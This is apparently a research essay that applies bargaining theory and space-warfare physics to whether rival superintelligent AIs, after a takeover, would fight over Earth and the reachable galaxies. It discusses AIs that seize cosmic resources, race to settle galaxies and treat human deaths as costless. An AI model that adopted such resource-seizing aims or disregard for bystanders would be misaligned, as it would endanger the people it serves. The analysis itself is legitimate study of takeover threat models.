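One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An AI that cares about the number of stars rather than the percentage would be reluctant to give that up. Two rivals that would lose 30 galaxies by fighting likewise have a reason to avoid war, but the range of divisions that both prefer to war covers only two billionths of the stake.

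### What impatience changes

So far the rivals have cared as much about the distant future as about the present. Now suppose that each values a resource 1% less for every year it has to wait. A ten-year delay then reduces the value of everything that comes after it by about 9.6%, since 0.99^10 is about 0.904. This is about 48 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe over the same period.

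If r is the yearly discount rate and T is the length of the delay in years, the share of the stake lost to delay is

1 − [(1 − r)(1 − s)]^T,

where s is Ord's one part in 5 billion. Discounting outweighs cosmic expansion whenever r is greater than s, so an AI would have to be almost perfectly patient for the galaxies to be the larger loss. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes an exception to its low estimate for AIs to which a month's delay would cost much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of just 0.0012% a year is enough to make a month cost one part in a million.

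The speed of recovery also matters far more to an impatient AI. At a discount rate of 1%, it would lose about 54% of the stake's value to the 78-year recovery and about 0.3% to the four-month recovery. An AI with no discount rate would lose only 16 billionths of that value to the 78-year recovery.

However, an AI that discounts at 1% a year would hardly be fighting over distant galaxies. It would value resources that arrive in 1,000 years at about 0.004% of the same resources today, and even light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The AI would be fighting over Earth and perhaps the nearest planets, so the 9.6% is a share of a much smaller total. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that such an AI would be less interested in taking over if much of the value would fade before it had finished.

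A very patient AI might want to wait before using its resources. Ord explains that erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and that the universe is still cooling. Energy saved for 500 billion years could in principle power a trillion times as much computing as it can now. Ord notes that other researchers have questioned the value of this strategy, and that hardware may never work reliably in such cold. Still, an AI that planned this way would only need to secure its galaxies before they slipped out of reach, and a ten-year delay would make almost no difference to that.

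### Earth or the cosmos

The table shows what two rivals would lose in a war that did no lasting damage but kept both from using any of the stake for ten years.

| What the rivals are contesting | No discounting | Discounting at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The use of Earth for 100 years | 10% | 15% |
| The use of Earth for 1,000 years | 1% | 9.6% |
| Every reachable galaxy | 0.0000002% | 9.6% |

The loss for patient rivals falls by a factor of 50 million from the top of the table to the bottom. It changes little for impatient rivals because they care mainly about the next century or two. The first row is higher for them because they miss the ten years they value most.

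The cost of physical destruction also depends on whether the rivals want resources beyond Earth. A war that permanently ruined half of Earth's resources would destroy half the stake if the rivals wanted only Earth. But Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains at least 10^21 stars. If the rivals wanted those too, and a copy of the winner had already left for other stars, even losing the Sun and all its planets would leave almost the whole stake intact.

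For patient rivals, a war over Earth would probably also be a war over the cosmos, because whoever controlled all of Earth's factories and launch sites could keep its rival from ever leaving. The stake would be smaller if the two had already made a reliable agreement about space, or if one of them had no use for anything beyond Earth. In either case, the top rows of the table would apply, and even patient rivals would have something substantial to lose by fighting.

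### Third parties and permanent losses

A patient superintelligence loses very little from a delay as long as the galaxies are still free when it reaches them. But during a ten-year war, another AI might catch up with both rivals and take the galaxies itself. Suppose a third party has no chance of taking everything in peacetime but a 2% chance if there is a war. For two risk-neutral rivals, the war then carries a combined expected loss of 2% of the stake, which is ten million times what they lose to cosmic expansion. They would count this as a loss even though the third party would use the galaxies.

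The cost disappears if no third party could catch up. It is also smaller if the third party was growing fast enough to overtake the rivals anyway, since they should count only the extra risk the war creates. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats competition as another exception to its low estimate. If several AIs are in an industrial race and cannot coordinate, an AI that slows down for any reason could lose a substantial fraction of the resources.

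A war could also leave nobody able to expand into space. Bostrom's comparison between risk and delay applies here. If there is a 1% chance that neither rival recovers, their expected loss is 1% of the stake, five million times the loss from the ten-year delay. For patient superintelligences fighting over the cosmos, even a small chance of mutual destruction would therefore outweigh all the damage they could repair.

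Delay adds to this danger by keeping both rivals on one planet. Ord points out that a civilization spread over many planets and stars is far harder to wipe out. If a disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying everything on Earth, the expected loss from staying ten more years would be about 0.1% of the stake, which is 500,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion.

A superintelligence could protect itself by sending a probe into space with a copy of itself and enough equipment to start again elsewhere. This would remove most of the risk of permanent loss, which is most of what a war on Earth could cost a patient superintelligence that feared no third party. But if both sides' probes escaped, winning on Earth would no longer decide who gets the galaxies.

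## What would a war between star systems or galaxies cost?

If two superintelligences have settled every galaxy they can reach, each can gain more territory only by taking it from the other. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) concludes that a war between two sides that each held a galaxy would be defence-dominant, meaning that attacking would take far more resources than defending. Millidge is not a physicist and warns that he could easily be wrong about specifics. Some of his figures are wrong, but correcting them changes the reasons for his conclusion more than the conclusion.

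Millidge imagines an attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. A separate AI civilisation runs each galaxy. The two have roughly equal resources, have invented everything useful that physics allows, and draw energy from their stars through Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of collectors around a star. Nothing travels faster than light.

### Lasers and old information

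The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser powered by its Dyson spheres. Intergalactic space would absorb almost none of the beam. The defender would get no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the attack. Millidge supposes that lasers all over Andromeda could focus 10^35 watts on a region a few hundred kilometres wide.

He thinks this would need apertures thousands of kilometres across, which is far too small. Light spreads as it travels, and it spreads less if it comes from a wider source. The width of the spot is roughly λL ÷ D, where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture. For light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 100 km wide,

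D = (10^−6 m × 2.4 × 10^22 m) ÷ 10^5 m ≈ 2.4 × 10^11 m,

or about 1.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An aperture of 5,000 km would produce a spot nearly 5 million kilometres wide, more than three times the width of the Sun.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a review of the essay's physics, catches this mistake but overcorrects. It puts the aperture at 100 to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance, but an aperture that large would focus the beam to a spot less than 2 km wide. The review also objects that nobody could synchronize lasers across a galaxy during a battle. But light would cross the smaller aperture actually needed in about 13 minutes, and an attacker planning millions of years ahead could schedule separate beams to arrive together. The laser would be enormous, but not obviously beyond a civilisation that builds Dyson spheres.

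Millidge also says that the beam could vaporize the Earth in 10 microseconds. Rob Wiblin, who presented the essay in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise gives a few microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, so a beam of 10^35 watts would need about two milliseconds. A single star like the Sun puts out that much energy in about a week.

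The age of the attacker's information limits the laser. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict where a target will be five million years later than the position it sees. It can do this for stars and for anything in a fixed orbit around one, but not for a habitat that changes course at random.

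If a habitat changed its speed by 100 metres per second, less than a third of the speed of sound in air, then five million years later it could be anywhere within 1.7 light years of its predicted position, ignoring gravity. If the attacker widened its beam to cover that whole area, the 10^35 watts would arrive at less than a tenth of the strength of sunlight on Earth. Millidge therefore expects a cautious defender to make itself hard to attack by taking its stars apart and spreading the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, which would fuse it for power.

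A moving habitat does not need to hide from an attacker who sees it as it was millions of years ago. The review is right that scattered habitats cannot hide, because they give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. A defender that keeps moving also does not need the black holes that Millidge suggests as shields, which, as the review correctly points out, bend light around themselves and concentrate some of it behind them.

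### Projectiles and warning time

To hit moving targets, the attacker needs a weapon that can steer. Millidge considers solid projectiles travelling at 90% or 99% of the speed of light, fast enough to destroy whatever they hit without carrying a warhead. During the last ten thousand to hundred thousand years of flight, they could survey the defender's galaxy, choose targets, and correct their course until impact.

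A projectile that travels 2.5 million light-years at 0.9 of light speed arrives about 280,000 years after the light from its launch, so the defender gets up to 280,000 years of warning. (Millidge rounds this to 250,000.) At 0.99 of light speed, the warning falls to about 25,000 years. These are upper limits, because the defender might not notice the launch. An attacker would keep its projectiles cold and dark and radiate their heat away from the target. The defender could post sensors far outside its galaxy and scatter dust in the projectiles' path, which would damage them and make them easier to see. Millidge thinks the defender would probably win this contest.

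Once a projectile has been found, the defender only has to push it off course, since nearly everywhere else it could go is empty. The physics review counts this as a weak point in the essay, because the push is harder than it sounds. In its example, a projectile of a billion kilograms is one light-hour away and travelling at 0.9 of light speed. To make it miss by 100 km, the defender has to change its sideways velocity by 25 metres per second, which the review estimates would take about 10^20 joules of laser energy. But accelerating the projectile took about 10^26 joules, a million times as much. With a tenth of the time, the defender would need ten times the push, and the ratio would still be about 100,000 to one.

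An attacker could try to overwhelm the defences by mixing decoys with waves of projectiles that split into fragments and dodge. But each fragment has to carry the fuel it uses to dodge, whereas a laser beside a star can keep firing for as long as the star shines.

### Invasion fleets

An attacker can destroy a galaxy's infrastructure with lasers and projectiles, but to take possession of the galaxy it must send ships that can slow down on arrival. *Decelerating*, a post about exploring the universe, explains why this takes so much fuel. The mass a rocket needs at the start grows exponentially with the speed it has to lose, because it must also slow the fuel it has not yet burned. With an exhaust speed of a tenth of light speed, a rocket needs a starting mass of 243 tonnes to stop one tonne from half the speed of light, and about 2.5 million tonnes to stop it from 0.9 of light speed.

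A magnetic sail avoids most of this cost by dragging against the thin gas between the stars. But the drag gives off radiation, as a rocket's exhaust does, so either way the defender can see the fleet braking, which Millidge expects to take thousands of years. The ships would then have to fight millions of years away from their own supplies, against an enemy with all its industry close by.

He therefore thinks an invasion could work only late in a war, after long bombardment. Small self-replicating probes would slip through gaps in the damaged defences and multiply in the wreckage. They would eventually build their own lasers, which they could aim using information hundreds or thousands of years old instead of millions.

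### Would the attack cost more than it gained?

Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain from what was left of the defender's galaxy. The war would last millions or even billions of years and permanently reduce what both sides could achieve. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with fewer of them than if it had not attacked.

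The attack would use too little energy to support this. Running a 10^35-watt laser for five million years would use less than a millionth of the energy that a galaxy like the Milky Way could get by fusing its hydrogen. The same power could launch a trillion of the billion-kilogram projectiles in about 20 minutes. A risk-neutral attacker that spent a millionth of a galaxy would break even with one chance in a million of capturing another galaxy intact. A patient attacker would also lose little by waiting. At the rate Ord gives, about 0.1% of the reachable galaxies would slip out of reach in five million years.

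So the conclusion has to rest on the odds of winning and on retaliation. A defender that can turn projectiles aside with a millionth of the energy needed to launch them can counter almost any barrage from an equal rival, which leaves the attacker little chance of conquest however much energy it uses. If the defender survived and its return fire destroyed just 0.1% of the attacker's galaxy, that loss would be at least a thousand times as large as the energy used to power the laser. But an attacker that had also scattered itself among moving habitats might lose very little. Nobody knows how low the odds of conquest would be against untested defences, and a patient risk-neutral AI would care about the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in a billion.

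The physics review also concludes that defence would probably win at this distance, but argues that Millidge's result is circular because it assumes equal rivals. This objection is too strong, because equality alone would not make launch take a million times as many resources as deflection. But real rivals might be unequal, particularly in how well they had prepared, and that does matter.

Hacking could change the result more completely. Millidge sets it aside because cryptography strongly favours defenders. In *An Alien War Nightmare* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson also guesses that civilisations with mature technology would be nearly immune to hostile messages. If they are wrong, an attacker could take over an undamaged galaxy by sending a message at the speed of light, using almost no resources.

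### How distance changes the balance

Distance helps defenders because it makes the attacker's information older and gives defenders more warning. The table shows how quickly both advantages shrink at shorter distances. The third column shows how far a target could be from its predicted position after changing its speed by 100 metres per second. The last column applies only if the defender sees the launch.

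| Rivals | Age of laser targeting data | Target's possible distance from prediction | Warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars, at their average distance | 25 minutes | 150 km | 80 seconds |
| Stars 4 light years apart | 8 years | 25 million km | 5 months |
| Opposite sides of the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 630 billion km | 11,000 years |
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 5 million years | 16 trillion km | 280,000 years |

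Between neighbouring stars, an attacker could spread the output of one Sun-like star over every position the target could occupy, and the light would still be about 140 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. The target would have to change its speed by more than a kilometre per second to reduce the light to the strength of ordinary sunlight. Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly balanced at this scale, and gives defenders only a small advantage.

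In the 80,000 Hours interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, the futurist similarly says that war looks unlikely on some scales but not on others. Objects in orbit around the Earth are close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous there. Mars is safer at present, since a missile would take months to arrive and its target could move. As travel between the stars improves, each system could become easy to reach, and Sandberg doubts that several hostile parties could share one for long. Fighting across a galaxy may again take too long to be practical, though he thinks this is unclear and depends partly on physics.

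Sandberg expects the most peace on the largest scales, where cosmic expansion eventually cuts regions off from one another. He considers a doomsday weapon that triggers false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. Even this weapon could not destroy everything, because the collapse would never reach regions that are receding fast enough.

Distance also gives a growing defender time to develop weapons that the attacker didn't know about when its fleet left. The video channel Kurzgesagt imagines aliens 42 light years away who send an invasion fleet at a quarter of the speed of light. The fleet takes 168 years to reach Earth, and its builders know only what Earth was like 42 years before it left. A fleet that arrived in 2023 would have left in 1855 with news from 1813, and would face nuclear weapons instead of wooden warships. Two mature superintelligences would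 no longer surprise each other with new inventions, so this protection matters most while they are still developing.

Hanson is less confident than Millidge that distance would prevent war. He agrees that civilisations would keep valuable things in unpredictable places, and that the side with more forces nearby would usually win a local fight. But he imagines two expanding civilisations that share a border instead of being separated by empty space. One of them might be better at gathering resources from its interior and moving them to the front. If defence had only a modest advantage, that civilisation could push its neighbour back, perhaps without much fighting, because the weaker side would see that it was bound to lose. An advance at 2% of the speed of light might be fast enough to take all of the neighbour's territory in the roughly hundred billion years before the expansion of the universe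 separates the galaxy clusters. Where three civilisations met, two could ally against the third.

Hanson's attacker avoids most of the problems in Millidge's essay because it advances from territory it already holds, with its industry close behind. His scenario requires the attacker to move large forces quickly and with few resources, which he doubts is possible. A tiny seed can grow into a whole civilisation by using local materials, but no similar method exists for moving an existing army.

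### When the threat to attack is not credible

Suppose that A is deciding whether to attack B's galaxy. With the galaxy as the stake in Fearon's model, and any damage from retaliation included in A's cost, attacking is worth

p(1 − d) − c_A

to A. If A has a 1% chance of success, the war would destroy a tenth of the galaxy and A would lose the equivalent of 5% of a galaxy, the attack is worth 0.009 − 0.05 = −0.041. A does better by staying at home. As in the earlier case of a rival whose value for war is negative, B can ignore the threat and concede nothing. Whoever settled the galaxy first keeps it, whatever their combined costs of war would be.

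Impatience weakens the threat further. Even travelling at 90% of the speed of light, an attacker could not capture the galaxy for at least 2.8 million years. If it discounted the future by only one part in a million each year, it would value a galaxy captured then at about 6% of the value of one it held now.

One of the two exceptions Millidge allows is that an attacker might find a young civilisation that had not yet scattered its infrastructure. If the attack had an 80% chance of success, destroyed half the galaxy and cost 1% of the galaxy's value, the attacker would expect to gain 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.39 of that value, so the threat would be credible.

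The attacker might also hate its rival. Sandberg's example is a civilisation that cares above all about preventing suffering and believes that its neighbour is causing it. Suppose A counts every loss to B as an equal gain for itself. In the first example, B would expect to lose 10.9% of its galaxy, which raises A's value for war from −0.041 to +0.068 and makes its threat to attack credible. But both sides would still prefer a deal in which B left between 6.8% and 10.9% of its galaxy unused. Wiblin makes the more general point that an ideological attacker with a concrete aim could probably achieve it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade.

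### The race for unclaimed galaxies

None of this protects an unsettled galaxy, which has no sensors or lasers to stop an arriving probe. The first superintelligence to build them there gets the defender's advantage. Millidge expects wars over most galaxies to be short and to happen only early on, when two colonisers arrive at about the same time. Wiblin calls this period a cosmic land grab, and thinks a few million years of settlement may fix who owns what almost permanently. Olson (2016) treats both the edge of the affectable universe and galaxies that other civilisations have already filled as limits on expansion.

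Over these distances, a slightly faster ship can matter more than a long head start. If two probes left for Andromeda at the same time, one travelling at 91% of light speed would arrive about 30,000 years before one travelling at 90%. The faster probe's owner could use that time to build defences, so each rival has a strong reason to put more resources into speed.

Stopping the other side from launching at all would be more effective, and *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats this as one purpose of winning on Earth. Defence dominance makes that victory more valuable, because the loser has no realistic chance of taking back what the winner settles. Two superintelligences could therefore have strong reasons to leave each other's galaxies alone once settled, and still be willing to fight over the launch sites.

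In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects an even earlier struggle over whether anyone should leave the solar system. A strong world government might ban interstellar colonies because they would be too far away to control, and the ban could fail permanently if even one group escaped. A superintelligence would face a similar problem if it doubted that its distant copies would keep its goals.

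If the rivals agreed in advance on who would settle which galaxies, defence dominance would help them keep the agreement, because each could hold its share without trusting the other. The danger would come before both had settled in and prepared their defences.

### What defenders pay in peacetime

A defender has to scatter before war begins, because a laser beam arrives without warning and destroys anything still in a predictable orbit. The lasers are also hard to identify as weapons beforehand, because they look much like the equipment a peaceful civilisation would use to send power between its own stars.

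The defender therefore has to keep spending resources on dispersal. It must lift hydrogen out of its stars, use fuel on random course changes, keep spare industry and sensors in obscure orbits, and give up the convenience of collecting energy around a fixed star. For a superintelligence, the slower communication may be worse. A signal can cross an Earth-sized computer in about 40 milliseconds but takes a year to travel between habitats a light year apart. Millidge expects the fastest and most powerful minds to need dense computing cores, which are also the easiest targets for a distant laser.

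Both rivals would bear these costs even if neither ever attacked, whereas Fearon's model assumes that peace has no costs. Hanson's border scenario could consume far more resources. Civilisations would have to decide how much to fear their neighbours long before they met them, and many might tax their interiors heavily for billions of years to build up forces at the edge. If two equally prepared civilisations then met, most of those forces would have been wasted. Hanson thinks the build-up could consume much, or even the vast majority, of the available resources.

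## What happens to the settlement as the costs approach zero?

If two patient superintelligences fought on Earth over every reachable galaxy, they might lose only two billionths of the stake, provided they could repair the damage and no third party caught up with them. The bargaining range would be just as narrow. If each side knew the other's strength and costs exactly, both would still prefer a deal to war. But because the range would be so narrow, a small doubt about strength could make war more likely than a settlement.

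### The limit when both sides know everything

As the costs approach zero, the bargaining range shrinks to the single split x = p, and bargaining power has less effect on the settlement. In Fearon's $100 game, where war costs each player $20, the player who makes the only offer gets $70 and the other gets $30. If war cost each of them one cent, the proposer would get $50.01 and the responder $49.99.

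As long as both costs are above zero, however small, both sides strictly prefer the split at p to war. When both costs are exactly zero, war is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is what the split gives them. Both sides are then indifferent between the split and war, so the theory predicts neither. Under any other division, one side gets less than it would win on average by fighting, so it prefers war.

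A war at zero cost would waste nothing that the fighters value. Being risk-neutral, they would not mind the gamble either.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers cases in which no outcome is better than conflict for everyone involved, such as when an agent wants only to make its rival worse off, or would rather punish its rival forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. But even without spite, two risk-neutral rivals with good backups and precise weapons could come very close to having no settlement that both prefer to conflict.

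### People outside the bargain

The costs c_A and c_B include only what the two AIs lose by fighting. Their war could make Earth uninhabitable and kill everyone on it, but if neither AI needed people or cared about them, those deaths would add nothing to either cost. The bargaining range could still be two billionths of the stake wide.

Citizens can sometimes remove a leader who starts a war at their expense, but people caught between two superintelligences might have no similar power over either of them. Clifton points out more generally that a conflict can be very costly by human standards but cost the AIs little by their own.

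A little concern for people could make war much worse for A. If A would give up one millionth of the stake to keep humanity alive, it would lose an extra millionth in a war that was sure to kill everyone. That is 500 times what both rivals together would lose from a ten-year delay.

A peaceful deal spares bystanders the danger of the fighting itself, but it does not necessarily protect them, because two AIs could divide Earth between them and leave no room for anyone else. Suppose, however, that A would protect humanity if it controlled even a small part of the stake, and B would not. A split could put Earth in A's share for certain, whereas a war with even odds would give people at most a 50% chance of being protected. People would therefore prefer that split even if both AIs were indifferent between it and war.

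### Doubt about the other side's costs

So far each side has known exactly what the other would accept. In Fearon's model of private information, A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Both know the odds of winning, but only B knows B's cost of war.

Suppose A demands x = p + y, where y is the amount it asks for beyond its average winnings. B gives up y if it accepts and c_B if it fights, so it fights whenever c_B is less than y. Raising y therefore gets A a better deal if B accepts, but makes war more likely.

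Suppose A thinks that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C. The chance of war is then y/C. If A raises its demand by a tiny amount, it gains that amount whenever B accepts, which has a probability of 1 − y/C. But the increase also makes war slightly more likely, and each extra war replaces a share of p + y with one worth p − c_A, a loss of y + c_A. The best demand balances the two:

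1 − y/C = (y + c_A)/C, so y = (C − c_A)/2.

A therefore demands p + (C − c_A)/2, and the chance of war is (1 − c_A/C)/2. If c_A is C or more, A does best to demand only p, which B always accepts. (The formula also assumes that the demand comes to less than the whole stake.)

The table applies this to a $100 prize with even odds.

| A's cost | Highest cost B might have | A's demand | Chance of war |
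|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $40 | $60 | 25% |
| 2 cents | 4 cents | $50.01 | 25% |
| Almost nothing | $40 | Almost $70 | Almost 50% |
| $20 | $20 | $50 | 0% |

Between the first two rows, every cost falls to a thousandth of its former level, but A and B fight just as often. A asks for much less above the even split, but B's incentive to accept shrinks in the same proportion. The frequency of war also stays the same for other distributions of B's cost, as long as A was not already demanding everything.

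Lower war costs reduce the fighters' expected losses. In the first row, war costs A $20 and B an average of $5, because B fights only if its cost is below $10. With a 25% chance of war, their combined expected loss is $6.25. In the second row, it is about six tenths of a cent. Bystanders' expected losses don't fall if wars are as frequent as before and do them the same harm.

In the third row, only A's cost has fallen. A has little to lose by asking for too much, and the chance of war rises to one half as A's cost approaches zero. In the last row, only B's possible costs have fallen. A becomes more careful, and the chance of war eventually falls to zero.

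Two superintelligences could easily be in the situation described in the third row. B's cost of war depends partly on its patience, which A may not be able to observe. At even odds, a ten-year delay would cost B about a billionth of the stake if B were perfectly patient, but about 4.8% if B discounted the future at 1% a year. If A were patient and thought every cost in that range equally likely, it would demand about 52.4% of the stake and would have to fight about half the time.

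The uniform distribution is only an example. Fearon proves in his Claim 2 that the chance of war is above zero once A's own cost is small enough, provided A's beliefs meet one condition. As A raises its demand, the risk that the next small increase will lead B to fight, given that B would accept the current demand, must never fall.

Fearon shows that if B can announce, at no cost, what it would fight over, A will make the same demand whatever B announces, at least when A does not choose its demand at random. B would make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand, whatever it would really fight over, so A learns nothing useful from the announcement.

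Germany faced this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that St. Petersburg was certain to bluster somewhat. A costly action, such as mobilizing an army, is more believable than a warning because a bluffing state might be unwilling to take it. Fearon warns that such signals can also raise the risk of war. Superintelligences might have better ways to disclose what they know, but ordinary assurances would not be enough.

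Limiting A to one demand is less restrictive than it may seem. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) considers disputes in which only one side has private information and the course of the talks does not affect how a war would go. It finds that for nearly every bargaining procedure in such disputes, some single take-it-or-leave-it offer leads to the same risk of war and the same division of benefits. This is because if a weaker and a stronger B would both settle, they must settle for the same terms, since otherwise one would imitate the other to get the better deal.

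So if A can choose how to bargain, it can do no better than its best ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel also studied real international crises and found no statistically significant link between ultimatums and war. That fits their theory, in which a well-chosen longer negotiation carries the same risk of war as the best ultimatum.

### Doubt about the other side's strength

Rivals can also be unsure how a war would end. Suppose A believes it would win with probability p, and B believes that it would win with probability r. A will accept nothing below p − c_A, and B will let A have at most 1 − r + c_B. A deal is possible only if

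p + r − 1 < c_A + c_B.

The left side measures how far the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100%. If war costs the rivals a combined fifth of the stake, each can overestimate its chances by almost ten percentage points and they can still find a deal. If the combined cost is two billionths of the stake, they need to agree on the odds to about nine decimal places.

Fearon reports that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. By the formula, no deal could have satisfied both estimates unless war would cost the two sides combined nearly half the stake. Japan knew more about both armies, but announcing how good its own forces were would not have convinced Russia, which would have had no reason to believe it.

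Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusion about an uncertain event. If their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. Superintelligences might come closer to this ideal than generals do, but small differences between their simulations of a war, even in the ninth decimal place, could still matter.

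Private information about strength can cause war even if both sides reason well. Suppose B is either strong or weak, and only B knows which. A assigns probability q to B being strong. A would win against a strong B with probability p, and against a weak B with probability p + g. Each side knows both sides' costs.

A has two demands worth considering. The safe one is p + c_B, the most that a strong B will accept. A weak B will accept it too, since it has less to hope for from war. The bold demand is p + g + c_B, which a weak B will just accept but a strong B will refuse. The bold demand is therefore worth

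(1 − q)(p + g + c_B) + q(p − c_A)

to A on average. Subtracting the safe demand, p + c_B, leaves

(1 − q)g − q(c_A + c_B).

If A gambles, it gains g if B is weak. If B is strong, A loses its own cost of war, c_A, and the extra c_B it could have extracted from B by settling. A gambles whenever (1 − q)g is greater than q(c_A + c_B), where q is the probability that B is strong, and war then follows if B is strong.

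For example, suppose A is 90% sure that B is strong. A has a 50% chance of beating a strong B and a 51% chance of beating a weak one, and war would cost each side 0.05% of the stake. Then q = 0.9, g = 0.01 and the combined costs are 0.001. The expected gain from the bold demand is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. Because the gain is larger, A makes the bold demand, and war follows 90% of the time.

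A takes this gamble for an expected gain of one ten-thousandth of the stake. The safe demand would give it 50.05% for certain, and the gamble is worth 50.06% on average. A expects to fight, but it would lose so little by fighting that a one in ten chance of an extra percentage point justifies the risk.

The condition for gambling can also be written as

q < g/(g + c_A + c_B).

With the same gap in strength and costs of 0.001, A makes the safe demand only if it is at least about 91% sure that B is strong. If the combined costs fall to two billionths, A has to be more than 99.99998% sure. As the costs approach zero, the required certainty approaches 100%, so even a slight doubt that B is strong eventually makes A gamble, however small the gap.

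War is most likely when A is nearly certain that B is strong but still makes a bold demand that only a weak B would accept. If A thought B was more likely to be weak, it would make the same demand, but B would accept it more often. The risk of war falls to zero only when A is sure enough of B's strength to make a smaller demand that B would accept whether weak or strong.

Two very capable rivals might know a great deal about each other, which would reduce both their disagreement about who would win a war and their uncertainty about each other. Peace depends on whether this disagreement and uncertainty shrink faster than the costs of war. They might not, since a single secret flaw in one side's software could change the odds of winning by more than one percentage point.

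Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a model where a government divides resources with an armed group. The government offers enough to guarantee peace if it is only slightly unsure how strong the group is, but prefers to risk war if it is very unsure. In the two-type model, as the costs of war fall, less doubt is needed for the government to risk war.

Bluffing also carries little risk when the costs of war are low. A weak B that refuses the bold demand, hoping A will come back with a lower one, loses nothing even if A attacks instead, because the demand was worth exactly as much to it as war. When B's costs are high, A can use them to claim a larger share, but as they vanish, the most A can safely demand falls to its average winnings from war against the strongest possible B.

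### Can any procedure guarantee peace?

An ultimatum lets A gamble. The rivals might avoid war if they used an arbitrator or a long exchange of offers instead. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask whether any procedure can guarantee peace when each side can still reject a settlement and fight.

A theorem called the revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check every possible negotiating procedure. An imaginary mediator could reproduce the outcome of any negotiation by asking each side for its private information and then making the moves that side would have made. If the original strategies were in each side's interest, so is telling the mediator the truth. It is therefore enough to check procedures in which honesty is in each side's interest. If none of those can guarantee peace, no other procedure can.

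Fey and Ramsay find that when the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, some procedure can always keep the peace. An arbitrator who knows the odds of winning can propose a split that matches them (x = p). Each side prefers this split to war whatever its own costs are, so the arbitrator does not need to know them. If a side's cost could be as low as zero, every procedure that guarantees peace must give each side, on average, the share it would expect to win by fighting, before costs, whether its own cost is high or low.

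A side can therefore profit from its willingness to fight only if there is some risk of war. In the first row of the earlier table, A expects $52.50 from making its demand but would get only $50 from the arbitrator. A would rather have the power to issue an ultimatum, even though the two sides together would lose $6.25 to war on average.

Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. If A is as strong as B thinks possible, and B is as strong as A thinks possible, the chances of victory that they each expect add up to more than 1, because each knows its own strength but has to allow for a weaker opponent. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the excess over 1 is greater than the combined costs of war, no procedure can guarantee peace. Otherwise, some procedure can.

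In the two-type example, A expects to win with probability 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.501, and a strong B expects to win with probability 0.5. These probabilities sum to 1.001, and the excess over 1 equals the combined costs of war. An arbitrator could therefore barely keep the peace by giving A 50.05% of the stake, which would leave A and a strong B each with exactly what they expect from war. If the costs were any lower, no division would satisfy both, and no negotiation could guarantee peace.

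An arbitrator cannot give a strong B better terms than a weak B if both settle peacefully, because the weak B could claim to be strong. Every B must therefore receive what the strongest possible B requires. If A has private information too, every A must likewise receive what the strongest possible A requires, and the stake is not large enough to satisfy both.

Uncertainty about costs does not create this problem, because B's costs don't affect what A would win in a war. Both sides do better with the split at p than with war, whatever B's costs turn out to be. Uncertainty about costs also shrinks as the costs do. If a rival's cost is known to be below a millionth of the stake, the other side's estimate of it can be wrong by at most that amount. Uncertainty about strength need not shrink with costs, because the odds of a war can be very uncertain even if it costs nothing.

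Fey and Ramsay mention one remedy, in which a third party pays both sides to settle. The payment has to cover the difference between the excess and the costs of war. In the example with costs close to zero, that is about a thousandth of the stake. If the stake is 20 billion galaxies, the third party would have to supply the equivalent of 20 million galaxies, which no human third party could do.

### How often would they have to fight?

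A procedure that cannot guarantee peace might still make war rare. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) calculates the lowest risk of war that any procedure can achieve, assuming the rivals can sign contracts that an outside party will enforce. Rivals without such an enforcer cannot get the risk any lower.

In their model, as in Powell's, the cost of war is the share d that it destroys. If d is more than half, an even split always prevents war. If d is below a threshold that depends on the rivals' doubts, every procedure carries some risk of war.

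In the numerical example, each side has one of four equally likely levels of strength and knows only its own. A procedure can guarantee peace if war would destroy about 29% or more of the stake. The table shows the lowest achievable risk of war when war would destroy less than that.

| Share of the stake destroyed | Lowest possible chance of war |
|---|---|
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
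| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

As the destruction approaches zero, the chance of war approaches a limit that is at least the chance that one or both sides are stronger than the weakest type. In this example, both sides are of the weakest type one time in 16, so the limit is at least 15/16, or about 94%. If strength varies continuously, two rivals almost never both have the lowest possible strength, so the chance of war approaches 100%.

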